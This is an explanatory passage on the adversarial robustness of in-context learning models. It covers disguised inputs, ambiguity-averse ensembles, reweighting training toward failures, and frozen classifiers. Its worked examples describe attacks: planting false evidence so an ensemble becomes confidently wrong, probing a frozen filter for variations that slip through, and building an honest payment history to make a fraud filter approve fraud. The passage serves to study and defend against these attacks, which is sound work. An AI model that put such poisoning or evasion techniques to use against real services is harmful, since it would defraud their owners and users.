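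An opponent can also leave the examples in the context unaltered and disguise the case the model must classify. Kumano studied tasks with two classes of points, where each new task is a random rotation of the same shape. He proved that a deep enough transformer with linear attention, trained against disguised cases, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks as the number of unaltered examples grows. Ordinary training can't achieve this even with unlimited data. The guarantee covers only rotations of one shape, so the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks. It also covers only disguises below a certain size.

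The loss of accuracy can persist even with unlimited data, as an invented example shows. Suppose a first measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best ordinary rule relies more on the second measurement, which is more precise, and is wrong 1.3% of the time. If an opponent can move each case by a distance of 0.3, that rule is wrong 67% of the time. The best rule against such an opponent relies more on the first measurement. It is wrong 22% of the time under attack, but also 12% of the time without an attack. Kumano also proved that robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction to get equally close to its own best possible error.

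### Sensitivity to ambiguity

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, proposed training agents to recognize when they lack knowledge. They distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they aren't. A Bayes-optimal agent ignores the difference. If it has only one bet to make and its forecast for both coins is 0.5, it treats a coin it has tossed 1,000 times and found fair just like a coin it has never seen.

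An ambiguity-averse agent considers a set $\Delta$ of different priors and values each action $a$ by the worst of them:

$$\min_{p\in\Delta}\ \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,V_\theta(a),$$

where $V_\theta(a)$ is the action's expected payoff in task $\theta$. In the training method of Grau-Moya and colleagues, an ensemble of several models plays the role of this set. The models tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones, and the agent learns from experience how to act when they disagree. As evidence accumulates, the priors converge and the agent behaves like a Bayes-optimal one again. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that the method produced ambiguity-sensitive agents in basic decision problems, which is not the same as resisting an attack.

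The method should help most when an opponent picks an unfamiliar task, because the ensemble's forecasts then differ. Planted evidence can instead bring the forecasts closer together. For example, three forecasters might begin as if the first had already seen one head and one tail, the second five heads and one tail, and the third one head and five tails. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, they forecast heads with probabilities of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.50. If an opponent then adds 20 false tails, the forecasts fall to 0.25, 0.33 and 0.22. The ensemble seems more certain because these forecasts are closer together, although all three are badly wrong.

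An agent that assumes the worst about unfamiliar options also turns down some that would have given high rewards. An opponent could exploit this by making harmless cases look strange until the system refuses them.

### Training more on the failures

A trainer can also give more weight to the tasks on which the agent does badly. Suppose one task supplies 1,023 of every 1,024 training draws and another supplies the remaining one. Making the two equally common lowers the limit on the rare task's extra loss from 10 bits to 1, but raises the limit on the common task's extra loss from almost 0 bits to 1. Judged by these limits, the change helps only if an opponent forces the rare task in more than about 10% of contexts.

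The trainer should weight tasks by avoidable loss, which is the agent's loss minus the loss of the best possible agent, so the trainer must know how well the best possible agent would do. Even a forecaster who knows a coin's bias has an expected loss of 1 bit per toss if the coin is fair, and 0.47 bits if it has a 90% chance of heads. Weighting by total loss would therefore fill the training set with fair coins, where the agent's predictions can't get any better.

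Reweighting also can't add tasks. If the training set lacks a kind of attack, the agent never fails on it during training, so that attack's weight stays at zero.

### A frozen model without memory

A classifier with frozen weights that scores each case separately always gives the same answer to the same input. An opponent can submit variations until one gets through. If 10 out of 1,000 possible variations work, an opponent who tries them in random order needs about 91 attempts on average to find one. That variation then keeps working until the owner refits the weights. An in-context learner might stop accepting it after a few reported cases.

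The frozen classifier, however, doesn't learn from anything the opponent submits. Forged records don't change it, and a period of good behavior doesn't make it more lenient afterward. One person's submissions also don't affect how it classifies the next person's case.

This protection disappears if the inputs include history, such as the fraudulent share of the last 20 payments in the invented payment service. An opponent who made 11 honest payments of those 20 would push that share below one half, and the classifier would start approving fraud. Opponents can also influence the model when its weights are refitted on data they helped produce, but the owner has time to inspect that data first.

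Run and Ding list context poisoning and memory isolation among the problems that tests in unchanging environments tend to miss. A service could isolate memory by keeping a separate context for each user, so that one user's forged evidence can't affect decisions about another. That would stop a malicious shopper from spoiling other people's recommendations. It would protect a payment filter less, because a thief who has built up a good record mainly wants the filter to approve payments from their own account.
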